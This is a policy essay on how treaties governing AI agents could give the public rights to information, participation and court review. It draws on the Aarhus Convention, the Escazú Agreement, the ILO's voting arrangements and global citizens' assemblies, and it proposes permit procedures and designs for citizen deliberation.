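The right to participate applies before an authority decides whether to permit certain listed activities. The authority must tell the people concerned early, "when all options are open", and let them read the file free of charge and submit comments. It must then take due account of those comments in its decision and publish the decision with its reasons. The convention doesn't give people a veto, so the authority can still approve a refinery that every neighbour opposes.

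Access to justice means people can ask a court or another independent body to review a refusal of information or an unlawful permit. They can also challenge other breaches of environmental law, but only if they meet "the criteria, if any", in national law. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Slovak brown bears, that this condition left too much to national law for anyone to rely on the clause directly. National judges only had to interpret their own law in line with the clause as far as possible.

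The convention also requires these procedures to be fair and "not prohibitively expensive", which gives people specific grounds for complaint. A draft decision in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States* contains a finding that Bulgaria charged non-governmental organisations (NGOs) over five times as much as sole traders for one kind of appeal.

### A committee that hears the public

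A compliance committee of nine legal experts, who serve in a personal capacity, examines complaints that a party has broken the convention. Governments can report themselves or each other, and the convention's secretariat can refer cases, but most complaints come from the public, according to the Government of Ireland's *Aarhus Convention*. The Irish government counts nine accepted cases against Ireland since December 2013, and the public started all of them.

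By 2020, complaints from the public had reached number 183 across all the parties, while governments have complained about each other only a handful of times. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to complain under a treaty on AI agents, especially about a country whose models their own hospitals and banks use.

The committee's findings are not binding by themselves. They go to the Meeting of the Parties, which takes place every four years and normally decides by consensus. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that once the parties endorse a finding, it counts as their shared interpretation of the convention.

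One complaint against the EU shows how slowly this can work. In December 2008 ClientEarth, an organisation of environmental lawyers, complained that NGOs and citizens had almost no way to challenge EU decisions in the EU's own courts. The committee agreed in its findings, which it finished in March 2017. Transport & Environment's *EU violating standard on environmental justice* reports that the European Commission rejected the findings, although the EU had supported every previous one. At a meeting that September, the parties agreed to postpone their decision until 2021.

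In October 2021, almost 13 years after the complaint was filed, the EU changed its law and the parties endorsed the findings. Previously, NGOs could ask EU institutions to review only decisions on individual cases. They can now also challenge many generally applicable measures, and so can groups of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states.

The new right also has limits. *EU's Aarhus Regulation cannot be used to challenge indirectly a level of climate ambition* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a failed attempt by two civil society groups to challenge rules on how much greenhouse gas each EU country may emit. The EU's General Court held that the Commission had only implemented targets set by the legislature. An agent treaty could have the same weakness. If its text fixed a €10,000 limit on payments, people could challenge a regulator for misapplying it, but they could object to the figure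 itself only while governments were choosing it.

### When governments resist the findings

The committee came under more pressure in November 2025. According to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, Britain had said in advance that it would refuse to endorse the committee's findings that it did not routinely consult the public on draft environmental laws. The committee had adopted those findings only in October 2025, in response to a 2017 complaint about the bill that took Britain out of the EU's legal system.

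The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that the EU wanted to postpone findings that had arrived shortly before the meeting, arguing that governments had not had time to assess them. A few weeks is a short time to examine a legal finding, but Barritt and Leino-Sandberg point out that the parties had followed the same timetable at six previous meetings. After committee members objected to changing the rules retroactively, the EU gave way, and the parties postponed only the decision on Britain.

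The penalties are mild, too. Bulgaria received a formal caution in 2017, and the draft decision for the 2025 meeting proposed keeping it because Bulgaria still denied that it had to change its law. Belarus left the convention in 2022 after the other parties put its case to a vote, according to ClientEarth's *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*. The system also depends on voluntary contributions. The Council of the European Union reports that only about $20,000 was available for 2026 and the secretariat warned it might have to stop some of its work.

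A treaty on agents could fix several of these problems in advance. Findings could take effect after six months unless three-quarters of the parties voted against them, so one government could not hold them up. Parties could owe a fixed annual contribution. The text could also specify who may not sit on the committee. In 2025 the European Commission nominated one of its own lawyers, then withdrew the nomination after the chair, Norway and Switzerland objected. An AI committee should exclude serving officials and people who work for AI companies.

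### Being heard before a release

The existing rule closest to a public right over the release of AI agents concerns genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Like a model whose weights anybody can download, a modified plant may be impossible to recall once it has spread. Negotiators in 1998 could not agree on firm duties for GMOs, so the convention required public participation only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". In May 2005 the parties adopted an amendment to strengthen this requirement.

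The United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* requires authorities to let the public comment before they decide whether to allow a release or sale. The authority must publish a summary of the application, its assessment report if available, and later its decision with reasons. Some information can never be confidential, including a general description of the organism, the applicant's name and address, the intended uses, the plans for monitoring and emergencies, and the environmental risk assessment.

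States can make exceptions, however. They need not consult the public about selling a GMO that they have already approved or that is intended for research. They may also skip public participation for some outdoor releases if they have approved a comparable release and have enough experience with the organism in similar ecosystems.

The amendment is also weaker than the main convention because it requires a state only to "endeavour to ensure" that its decision takes due account of comments, while the convention requires the state to "ensure" this. A regulator that ignored every comment on a refinery would probably have broken the convention's rule, but under the amendment's wording it could argue that it had tried. The convention also guarantees its strongest right to go to court only under the article on refineries and similar projects, and that right extends to other participation duties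 only if national law allows.

The amendment entered into force on 20 April 2025, almost twenty years after its adoption, according to the United Nations treaty record. It needed ratification by three-quarters of the states that had been parties in 2005, and Ukraine's ratification in January 2025 started the final 90-day wait. It initially bound 33 parties. A newer list from the Dutch Treaty Database adds Croatia, for which the amendment took effect on 8 September 2026. The 34 parties are now the EU, all its members except Greece, and seven other countries, including Britain, Norway and Ukraine.

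The Secretariat of the CBD (2025), which serves the UN's biodiversity convention, expects the amendment to give a major boost to the international rules on GMO safety. There is little evidence yet of what the amendment has changed in practice. Some people already had similar rights under other laws. Allen & Overy's *General Court explains the concept of environmental law in the Aarhus Convention* describes a 2018 ruling that let NGOs request a review of the European Commission's approval of genetically modified food and feed. But the stronger right to comment on GMO releases took effect almost 27 years after governments adopted the Aarhus Convention. That delay is a warning to anyone who plans to leave public participation for a later amendment, because on the same timetable an agent treaty signed in 2027 would not provide such a right until around 2054.

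### What Latin America added

The Escazú Agreement, adopted in 2018 and in force since 2021, gives people in Latin America and the Caribbean the same three rights. It requires more support for people who would struggle to use them. For example, authorities must help people in vulnerable situations take part, and must make the process understandable to affected people who do not speak the official language.

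The agreement also allows courts to shift the burden of proof where appropriate. This would be useful in disputes over agents, because a customer whose savings have disappeared may be unable to prove what an agent did when the company has the logs. A court could instead require the company to show that the agent acted within its permissions.

Escazú's best-known provision obliges states to guarantee a safe environment for people who defend environmental rights. Aarhus forbids states to punish or harass people for exercising their rights under it, and in 2021 its parties created a special rapporteur who can intervene when someone is under threat. In a treaty on AI agents, the people who most need this protection would include employees who report dangerous tests and independent researchers whom a company threatens to sue.

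The public can send complaints to Escazú's own committee, but its first members took office only in 2023, so its record is too short to compare with that of Aarhus.

### Four clauses compared

The two European treaties closest to AI and new technology contain much weaker promises. Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, requires parties to "see to it" that fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine receive "appropriate public discussion". Article 19 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force, would require each party to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI are "duly considered" through public discussion and consultation, "as appropriate".

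| Clause | The state's duty | When it applies | Where the public can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus, Article 6 | Ensure that the decision takes due account of comments | Before it permits a listed activity | National courts and the committee |
| Aarhus GMO amendment | Endeavour to ensure the same | Before it permits a release or sale | The committee, and courts if national law allows |
| Oviedo, Article 28 | See to it that appropriate discussion takes place | No fixed moment | No complaint body for the public |
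| AI convention, Article 19 | Seek to ensure that discussion and consultation take place, as appropriate | No fixed moment | No complaint body for the public |

Suppose a government let banks connect agents to every customer's account without consulting anyone. Under Article 19, a citizen would have to show that the question was important, that consultation was appropriate and that the government had not even sought to arrange it. The government could cite a past conference on AI as evidence that it had. Under a clause like Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention, the citizen could ask for the published notice and the reasoned decision, and go to court if they did not exist.

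Strong verbs are only part of the difference. Aarhus has a softer clause on draft legislation, which requires governments to "strive to promote" participation, and the committee still found that Britain had broken it. The public had somewhere to send a complaint, and the clause described what participation involves, such as publishing drafts and setting enough time for comments. Oviedo's "see to it" is firmer, but Oviedo gives the public nowhere to complain and doesn't describe what participation involves.

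Hoxtell reports that during the talks on the AI convention, civil society groups warned that a treaty without enforceable rights could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. They also asked for independent oversight. In an earlier consultation, the more than 200 participants had differed on how strong monitoring and enforcement should be.

General clauses are still useful because a national debate under Article 19 could consider whether agents should handle people's savings at all, a question that a procedure for individual permits doesn't cover. A treaty could keep such a clause and add a specific one, such as: "Before permitting the release of an agent with a power listed in Annex A, each party shall publish the application, allow anyone 45 days to comment and publish a decision that answers the main objections. Anyone who commented may ask a court to annul a decision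 that breaks this rule."

### Giving non-governmental delegates a vote

All these rights leave the vote with governments. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, also gives votes to employers and workers. Each of its 187 member states can send four delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes individually. Governments have to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative employers' and workers' organisations in their country.

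The conference adopts a treaty if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour. If every delegate voted, the employers would have only a quarter of the votes, so they could not block a treaty alone, but they could block one with the support of slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates. In 2019 the conference adopted a convention against violence and harassment at work by 439 votes to 7, with 30 abstentions.

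Delegates cannot force a country to ratify what they adopt, but each member must normally put the text before its parliament or other competent authority within a year. Worker and employer organisations can influence the text before governments settle it, and can later complain if a state breaks an ILO treaty it has ratified.

The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. Trade unions have members, elections and a long history of bargaining with employers, but no comparable organisations represent people whose accounts an agent can empty or whose benefits it decides. A government could fill the seats with friendly consumer groups, or a company could fund some of those groups. Panels chosen by lot, which the next section covers, are another way to fill the seats.

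Giving industry a vote can also let it obstruct. In 2012 employers' delegates at the ILO disputed how its experts interpreted the right to strike, and the conference committee that examines countries' compliance could not agree on any cases to discuss that year. If a treaty on AI agents gave developers votes in its conference, it should keep them out of decisions on individual complaints.

### One release in 40 states

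A company wants to release an agent that can open bank accounts and move money in 40 states. All 40 have ratified an agent treaty, and the company is based in one of them, whose regulator leads the review. A business that uses the agent, such as a plumbing firm, would not need its own permit, because the procedure applies to the developer's release. The number of days for each step is illustrative.

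| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company applies |
| 5 | All 40 states publish a notice |
| 10 | The regulator publishes the file |
| 10–55 | Anyone can comment |
| 85 | The regulator publishes a reasoned decision |
| 85–115 | People can complain to a court |
| 175 | The court rules, if there was a complaint |

The notice on day 5 would name the company and the regulator, explain in plain language what the agent could do, and give the deadline for comments. Each state would publish it in its own official languages, and banks would show it to customers who might use the agent.

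The file would describe the agent's limits, the results of its safety tests, the person responsible for it and the plan for suspending it. The 45-day comment period would start only when the whole file was available. If translations arrived ten days late, the deadline would move by ten days.

Suppose a savings cooperative comments that many of its members share a phone with relatives. The agent confirms identity by sending a code to the customer's phone, so it could open an account in the wrong person's name. The regulator would have to add another identity check or explain in its decision on day 85 why the existing one is enough.

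If the regulator did neither, the cooperative could go to court. The judge would only have to decide whether the regulator had answered a relevant objection, not whether the agent was safe. That makes the right easier to enforce but also limits it, because a regulator that lost the case could write a proper answer and approve the same agent again.

The agent could not be released before day 115. If somebody complained, the court would decide within ten days whether to keep the agent off the market until it ruled on the complaint. Release would take almost four months without a complaint and almost six with one.

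People in the other 39 states need the same rights as those in the lead state. In a recent case that raised a similar issue, the Aarhus committee examined whether people in Portugal had been able to take part in Spain's decision to extend the life of the Almaraz nuclear plant. Going to court is also harder when several authorities share a decision. *Genetically Modified Organisms Regime* found that existing rules might close some of the gaps in judicial protection left by the EU's shared approval process, but that many more issues remained under Aarhus. Unlike the EU, the 40 states would have no common court. The treaty should therefore let people from all of them challenge the permit in the lead state's courts, remotely and without a fee. Each state should also remain free to block the agent from its own banks, with its own courts reviewing that choice.

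### Ways around the procedure

The company could mark most of the file as a trade secret. To limit this, drafters could copy the GMO amendment's list of information that is never confidential, and add the agent's powers, spending limits and main test results. The regulator could delay publishing details that criminals might exploit, as with the confidential notices discussed earlier, but let independent evaluators read those details and publish their conclusions. People should be able to challenge a redaction during the comment period, which should pause until they get an answer.

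A government might instead invoke security to avoid public participation. The Aarhus Convention lets a state skip participation for a national defence project if it "deems" that participation would harm its defence purposes, which leaves the judgment largely to the government that wants secrecy. An agent treaty could require the government to convince a judge with access to classified documents that participation would cause such harm, and to disclose publicly that it had used the exception. The treaty could also rule out the exception for any agent on sale to the public.

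Model updates are harder to deal with. If every update needed a new 115-day procedure, the company could not fix a security flaw in time, but if no update needed one, it could get approval for a weak agent and replace it with a much stronger one a month later. It is probably best to tie the permit to the agent's powers and tested capabilities. The company could then make minor updates after running the agreed tests and publishing a notice, and install urgent security fixes before giving notice. A new power, or a test score above an agreed level, would reopen the public procedure.

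Regulators could also exploit updates by issuing a series of short permits that each expire before a court can rule on them. In *Aarhus-Konvention* (2026), ÖKOBÜRO, an alliance of Austrian environmental groups, complains that Austrian provinces use short-term regulations this way to allow the killing of strictly protected animals. The treaty should let a court finish a case after the permit expires and apply its ruling to later permits that raise the same issue.

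Lobbyists could then flood the comment period. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 American proposal about internet rules were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. AI agents could now write that many comments with far more variety. Regulators should therefore respond to each distinct argument and ignore how often it appears. They should also publish records of their private meetings with the applicant and require organisations to disclose who paid for their comments.

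Even when a technical file is disclosed, a savings cooperative may not have the staff to read it in 45 days. The company can afford lawyers in all 40 states, and its application fee could pay for independent experts to help people who cannot afford their own. The treaty should have the regulator collect the fee and an independent body choose the experts, so that the company has no say in who examines its application.

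## Running citizens' assemblies across countries

Paid experts would help people who already want to comment on an agent's permit. Most people never will comment, because they don't read regulators' notices or don't have time to study a safety test. A citizens' assembly brings in some of them by choosing its members by lot, which is called sortition. The members, usually around 100 to 150 ordinary people, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers normally adjust the draw so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex and region.

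Most assemblies deal with local or national questions. An OECD report documented up to 800 examples in more than 30 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*. Very few organisers have tried to recruit members from around the world, and no treaty gives a global assembly a formal role.

### From the question to the reply

Suppose the parties to an agent treaty want a world assembly of 105 people to consider payments by agents. The wording of the question could affect the answer. "How can we make payments by agents safe?" assumes that agents will make payments, while "Should machines control your savings?" encourages members to say no. The Global Citizens' Assembly, a permanent body that first met in January 2026, asked its members "what changes, if any" people should make to the way they grow and eat food. The words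 "if any" allowed them to answer that nothing should change. The treaty's question could be "Which payments, if any, should an AI agent be able to make without a person's approval?" Supporters and critics of such agents should write the question together, and the members should be able to widen it.

No register lists everybody in the world, so organisers draw locations at random first, then people near them. For the 2026 assembly, an algorithm picked points on the world map, weighted by regional population, as *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes. Local partners then found candidates near each point, and a lottery chose one person from each pool, according to *Anna's story* from the Global Citizens' Assembly.

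The candidate pool is the weakest part of the process, because local partners will tend to approach people they know. One assembly member in 2026 was a leader of the Indigenous Wayúu people in Colombia. A lottery of the whole population would rarely select a community leader, though this one may have been an excellent choice. Recruiters could reduce this bias by knocking on randomly chosen doors and publishing how many people refused.

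Organisers also balance the final group. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* lists age, gender, geography, income, education and lived experience as criteria, and says members are paid so that poorer people can take part. For an assembly on AI agents, organisers should also balance attitudes to AI, since enthusiasts may be more likely to accept an invitation. They should include people without a bank account or a reliable internet connection, and lend equipment to those who need it. The 2026 organisers gave slightly more places to regions threatened by climate change. An AI assembly might do the same for regions with no AI developers, but such adjustments can change the result, so organisers should publish them before the draw.

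Members then need briefings from people who disagree. On payments, they might hear from a developer, a bank's fraud investigator, a security researcher and a disabled customer who relies on an agent to pay her bills. Each witness should be able to point out errors in the others' written material. Members should also be able to call witnesses the organisers left out.

Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, each with a trained facilitator. The Global Citizens' Assembly arranged its groups by time zone and gave every member a local host who helped with translation and practical problems. Grouping by time zone spares people from meeting in the middle of the night, but a member in Peru may hardly ever speak to one in Indonesia, so organisers have to pass arguments between groups. Translation software is fast and cheap in widely used languages but much less reliable in languages with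 little written material to train it on.

After the discussions, members draft recommendations in plain language. A lawyer can turn these into treaty text, which the members should check before they vote. The ballot should be secret, which matters most for members whose governments punish dissent. The assembly should publish the count and the minority's reasons.

The treaty would then have to require the "reasoned reply" described earlier. Its conference of parties could have four months to accept, amend or reject each of the assembly's recommendations and publish its reasons. Assembly members could be allowed to question the governments before the deadline.

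### What 105 people can represent

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each of the 105 members represents about 78 million. Only about twenty countries have that many people. If the draw followed population exactly, India and China would together get about 37 seats on average, and the United States four or five.

A state of 5 million people, such as Ireland or New Zealand, would get 0.06 seats on average, or one member in roughly every sixteen assemblies. The 2026 assembly had members from about 60 countries and territories, so more than half of UN member states had none.

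Governments are used to each state having one vote, whatever its population. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of fewer than 50,000 people, as one of two co-chairs of the next Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. If a 105-member assembly were drawn in proportion to population, her country would expect a seat less than once in 1,500 draws.

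Giving each country a seat would solve this, but Saint Kitts and Nevis would then have as many seats as India. Organisers could instead guarantee seats to regions, such as the Caribbean, or to small states as a group. Neither method would let a member speak for a particular country, and members should not claim to. A small state that wants its own citizens' considered view needs to hold its own assembly.

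Chance also affects the votes. Suppose the world's population would split exactly in half on a question. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 105 is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 105) ≈ 0.096, or about 10 percentage points.

If the world's population were evenly split, the share voting yes would fall between about 40% and 60% in 19 draws out of 20. A vote of 55 to 50 is therefore weak evidence of which side most people in the world would take, because another assembly drawn the same way could easily reverse it. The majority would need at least 63 of the 105 votes for its lead to exceed the margin of error.

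| Members | People each stands for | Seats a state of 5 million expects | Margin of error on a 50% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 78 million | 0.06 | 10 points |
| 420 | 20 million | 0.26 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 8 million | 0.61 | 3 points |

A larger assembly gives more reliable votes, but even with 1,000 members the state of 5 million would often have no seat. Translation would also be harder, as would keeping all the members in one discussion. A treaty could keep the assembly small and require a two-thirds majority, or 70 votes, for a formal recommendation. If a proposal got fewer votes, the assembly would report that its members were divided and give both sides' reasons.

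The formula accounts only for chance variation in a fair random draw. It leaves out the bias that can arise when people refuse the invitation or local partners recruit their acquaintances. It also treats votes as independent, although members have spent weeks together. A misleading briefing could push all 105 members in the same direction, and the vote would look like overwhelming public agreement.

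### The global assemblies of 2021 and 2026

The first attempt at a global assembly on this scale was the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which brought 100 people together online in late 2021, around the time of the UN climate summit in Glasgow. António Guterres endorsed it.

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation of the Global Assembly, found that some members received better translation than others. Speakers had to pause while interpreters worked, and the interpreters often had no time to convey nuance, personal stories or local background. English was the common language, so English speakers had easier access to information, and the organisers could not translate all of the learning material.

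The evaluators suggested trying live digital translation next time. But they valued interpreters who explained the circumstances behind a disadvantaged member's remarks, something software is unlikely to do well. In a discussion of AI agents, for instance, a listener in Sweden who heard only a literal translation of "my nephew has my bank code" would not learn that relatives in the speaker's town commonly share one phone.

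A second weakness was the agenda. Curato and colleagues thought its framing might have directed members towards cutting emissions rather than adapting to a hotter climate, a focus that could have favoured better-off people. An assembly on AI could have a similar problem if the organisers spent every briefing on the possible extinction of humanity and none on agents that decide benefit claims, or the reverse.

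The assembly had little visible effect on the summit. It presented a declaration in Glasgow while its members were still deliberating, but it had no formal role in the negotiations, and no government had to respond. Guterres's support could get the members a hearing but could not change the negotiators' positions.

The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly has tried to build firmer connections. Its supporters launched it in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others, and it worked with the Brazilian government on a role for citizens in the UN climate talks. Its first 105 members met online for fourteen three-hour sessions from 17 January to 14 March 2026. They produced 22 recommendations on food and climate, according to the assembly's *22 Calls to Action*.

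The organisers say that members reached consensus, which is impressive for people from so many countries. But it is easier to agree on a broad aim than on a figure. Members who all wanted "safe payments by agents" might disagree sharply over whether an agent should be able to spend up to €50 or €5,000 without approval, and a treaty would have to set that limit.

Timing was again a problem. Brazil's climate summit ended in November 2025, two months before the assembly met, so its recommendations could only influence later talks. An assembly on agents should finish several months before the parties begin drafting, because once governments have made compromises, they are reluctant to reopen them.

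The assembly's work on AI is also behind schedule. Patel and Wilson expected deliberations on AI to begin in early 2026 (*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025). In January, Rich Wilson, who co-founded the assembly, wrote that AI would follow "later this year" (DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80, Can Ordinary Citizens Change How*, 2026). At the end of October, the assembly's website still showed only the assembly on food and climate, with no sign that the AI deliberations had started.

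### What people told companies about agents

The closest thing to a public deliberation on AI agents so far is a forum that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in November 2025. It involved 503 people from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were industry partners.

The lab used deliberative polling. Researchers survey participants, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants do not have to agree on a text, which makes it easier to see how individual opinions change but leaves somebody else to turn the answers into rules. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefings for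 accuracy and balance.

The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agents had privacy protections and users kept control, for example by approving an action before the agent completed it. The published summaries give no percentages for this shift, so its size is unclear.

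Participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that adapted to their culture, as long as the agent asked about their customs instead of guessing from their location or language.

These views fit a treaty that requires approval for serious financial actions, but they do not settle how approval should work. Participants may imagine checking each payment, whereas in practice a clerk might approve two hundred transfers a day with little scrutiny. The forum also focused on how people would like to use agents, which is a natural question for companies with products to sell. Whether agents should be allowed to copy themselves, or break into a computer for a government, is a separate question that affects more people than the companies' customers.

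In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that joined the Stanford forum, asked what leeway and limits agents should have when they act for users. This is closer to the issues a treaty would cover. The non-profit also announced its own round of international dialogues on future agents. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider range of topics.

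Earlier deliberations on AI show that larger samples are possible, but participants can drop out. Meta's forum on generative AI, which Stanford also helped to run, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In a national deliberation in India, only 271 of the 570 people in the groups that researchers compared completed the final survey, Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India*. If the people who left were busier or less interested in AI than those who stayed, the final results would make the public look more engaged than it is.

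### Asking a billion users first

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, wants to reach far more people. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for using random selection to govern AI. She would prefer to hold deliberations in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly and, ideally, local referendums. In August 2026 she concluded that there might not be time for this.

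Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three tiers that run at different speeds. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never be allowed to do. AI models would summarise the answers into a draft global "constitution" within months. The summary would show where regions disagree, such as over individual privacy and economic development, instead of averaging their views.

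People would then discuss that draft with one another online in groups led by AI facilitators. They could reject its recommendations or supply better reasons for them. The slowest tier would be local and national citizens' assemblies and a final global one that the UN would convene. The final assembly could approve, change or replace everything that came before.

Landemore points to several trials. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one. Two years later, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in a week. But a small Anthropic team, with a few outside experts, still wrote the principles the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI's 2023 programme on public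 input funded ten teams, and Landemore, who advised it, says it never came close to using the company's reach.

She acknowledges the weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. *The Economist* also compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A model summarising the world's opinions could therefore replace them with views closer to its own. The companies would also control the models that process complaints about the companies.

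Landemore responds to the first weakness by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is uncomfortable because the correction took generations, and the excluded people suffered in the meantime. Her better answer is the slower tiers, in which people can check the machine's draft and discard it. These tiers are a safeguard only if somebody pays for them, and the companies might lose interest once they have a popular document from the first tier. Funders should commit the money for all three tiers before the chatbot consultation begins.

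A constitution written this way would help with some parts of an agreement on AI agents. Millions of answers could show whether people in most regions object to agents that hold property or sentence defendants, but they would be much less useful for deciding how often an operator should test an agent's off switch.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that rivals will slow down together only if they trust one another to keep to the slower pace, which requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own definitions of risk cannot reassure a rival government.

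They are right about the evaluators, but ordinary people cannot inspect a model, so as witnesses they would still depend on technical evaluators. Choosing those evaluators independently would probably build more trust than choosing the assembly by lot. The US government might also doubt whether the eighteen or so Chinese members could safely contradict their own government. An assembly could still judge whether the agreed pace was acceptable and whether governments had explained their decisions honestly.

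### Five templates and a Citizens' Track

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, worked with two partners in 2024 on ways to include citizens in decisions about AI. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists the five templates they produced, and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes some of them in more detail. Each template could serve a treaty on AI agents in a different way, though none was written for that purpose.

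| Template | How it works | Possible use for an agent treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Citizens examine AI summits and scientific reports | Question the UN panel's findings on agents that copy themselves |
| Independent global assembly | People from around the world deliberate on AI | Recommend which powers to bar |
| Distributed dialogues | Partners hold local discussions, and a global report combines the results | Learn how payments by agents affect families who share a phone |
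| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms gather the views of many participants | Collect objections before anyone settles the assembly's question |
| Commissioning body | Experts fund and advise existing assemblies that take up AI | Have a city's standing assembly consider agents in its benefits office |

The last template is the cheapest way to begin, since the assemblies already exist. The group's example is a standing climate assembly that looks at AI's effects on the environment. But standing assemblies are mostly in rich democracies, so this template would leave out many of the people a global process is supposed to include.

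The Citizens' Track, a campaign that grew out of this work, focuses on connecting public deliberation to the UN and AI summits. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of those meetings to create "docking points", places on the official agenda where they must hear and consider the conclusions of deliberating citizens. Davies also asks funders to support both community discussions and the institutions that link them to global talks. The campaign published its white paper around the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026 and later that month sent recommendations for the next one. In September, Citizens' Track on AI listed workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

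A citizens' assembly could realistically report first to the Global Dialogue in May 2027. But the Dialogue cannot adopt a treaty, so officials there might listen sympathetically but have no power to act. Supporters should also try to have the assembly included in the resolution that opens treaty negotiations. That resolution could set the date of the assembly's report and the deadline for an answer.

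### Nobody has to obey

Governments can ignore even a good assembly. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a referendum in 2018, and voters changed the constitution. The Irish government could organise that vote and carry out the result. No world government exists to do the same for a global assembly, and there is no world election in which voters could remove a minister who rejects its advice.

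National governments can disappoint assemblies too. Landemore and Wilson credit France's Citizens' Convention on Climate with influencing the country's most ambitious climate bill, while *AI and democratic publics* cites President Emmanuel Macron's assemblies as an apparent failure. The two judgments are compatible. The convention did affect the law, but Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without a filter". He then rejected some of them and his government weakened others, so many members felt cheated.

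Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades, though many states still violate it. She does not expect courts to enforce the constitution. She also suggests that states refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. That threat might work on a small country, but it seems unlikely to work on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

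Domestic purchasing is a more practical way to put pressure on AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people, serving two-year terms, who would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. If a government bought only models that followed one of the three, companies would have a reason to care about the council's choice. Landemore has also suggested, with the philosopher John Tasioulas, adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the appointed directors with one. The assembly could then affect decisions directly, but only at OpenAI and only if the company agreed.

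Governments would probably accept no more than the duty to reply in an agent treaty at first. They might agree to a slightly stronger rule for the list of barred powers, so that the parties could not remove a power from the list until an assembly had considered the change. This would delay a government that wanted to give agents such a power quietly, without giving the assembly's 105 members a veto over the treaty.

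### Steering, briefings and delay

The people who run an assembly can influence it without lying. Organisers choose the question, the local partners, the witnesses and the order in which members hear them. Facilitators can spend an hour on one proposal and ten minutes on another. If an AI developer pays for the event, members may never hear about that developer's worst incident.

Dividing these jobs gives some protection. The treaty's secretariat could pay for the assembly, a separate body could conduct the lottery, and a committee of opponents could approve the briefings. Organisers could also ask the wider public what to include before setting the agenda. They should publish every document and recording except those that identify a member who needs protection. These steps don't prevent subtle steering, but they let outsiders detect it and give governments less excuse to dismiss the result.

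The members' dependence on briefings is harder to remove. Most people cannot tell whether a test of an agent's hacking skills was good, and a confident expert may persuade them more easily than a careful one. The proposed American council would receive three months of training, with material from experts in government and industry. Because the council is meant to influence decisions made by those groups, independent critics ought to write part of the course.

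AI could simplify and translate the assembly's reading material and answer members' questions. It could also invent facts or present one political outlook as neutral. When the subject is AI itself, members would be learning about the industry from one of its products. A person should check all of the AI's output, and the assembly should be able to work without it.

Lay members are still well placed to make many of these decisions. Engineers can estimate how often an agent will pay the wrong person, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how many mistakes a pensioner should have to put up with in return for cheaper banking. The assembly should hear estimates from experts who disagree, then concentrate on that judgment. If a recommendation depends on a disputed technical claim, the members should say so, so that governments can reconsider the recommendation when the evidence changes.

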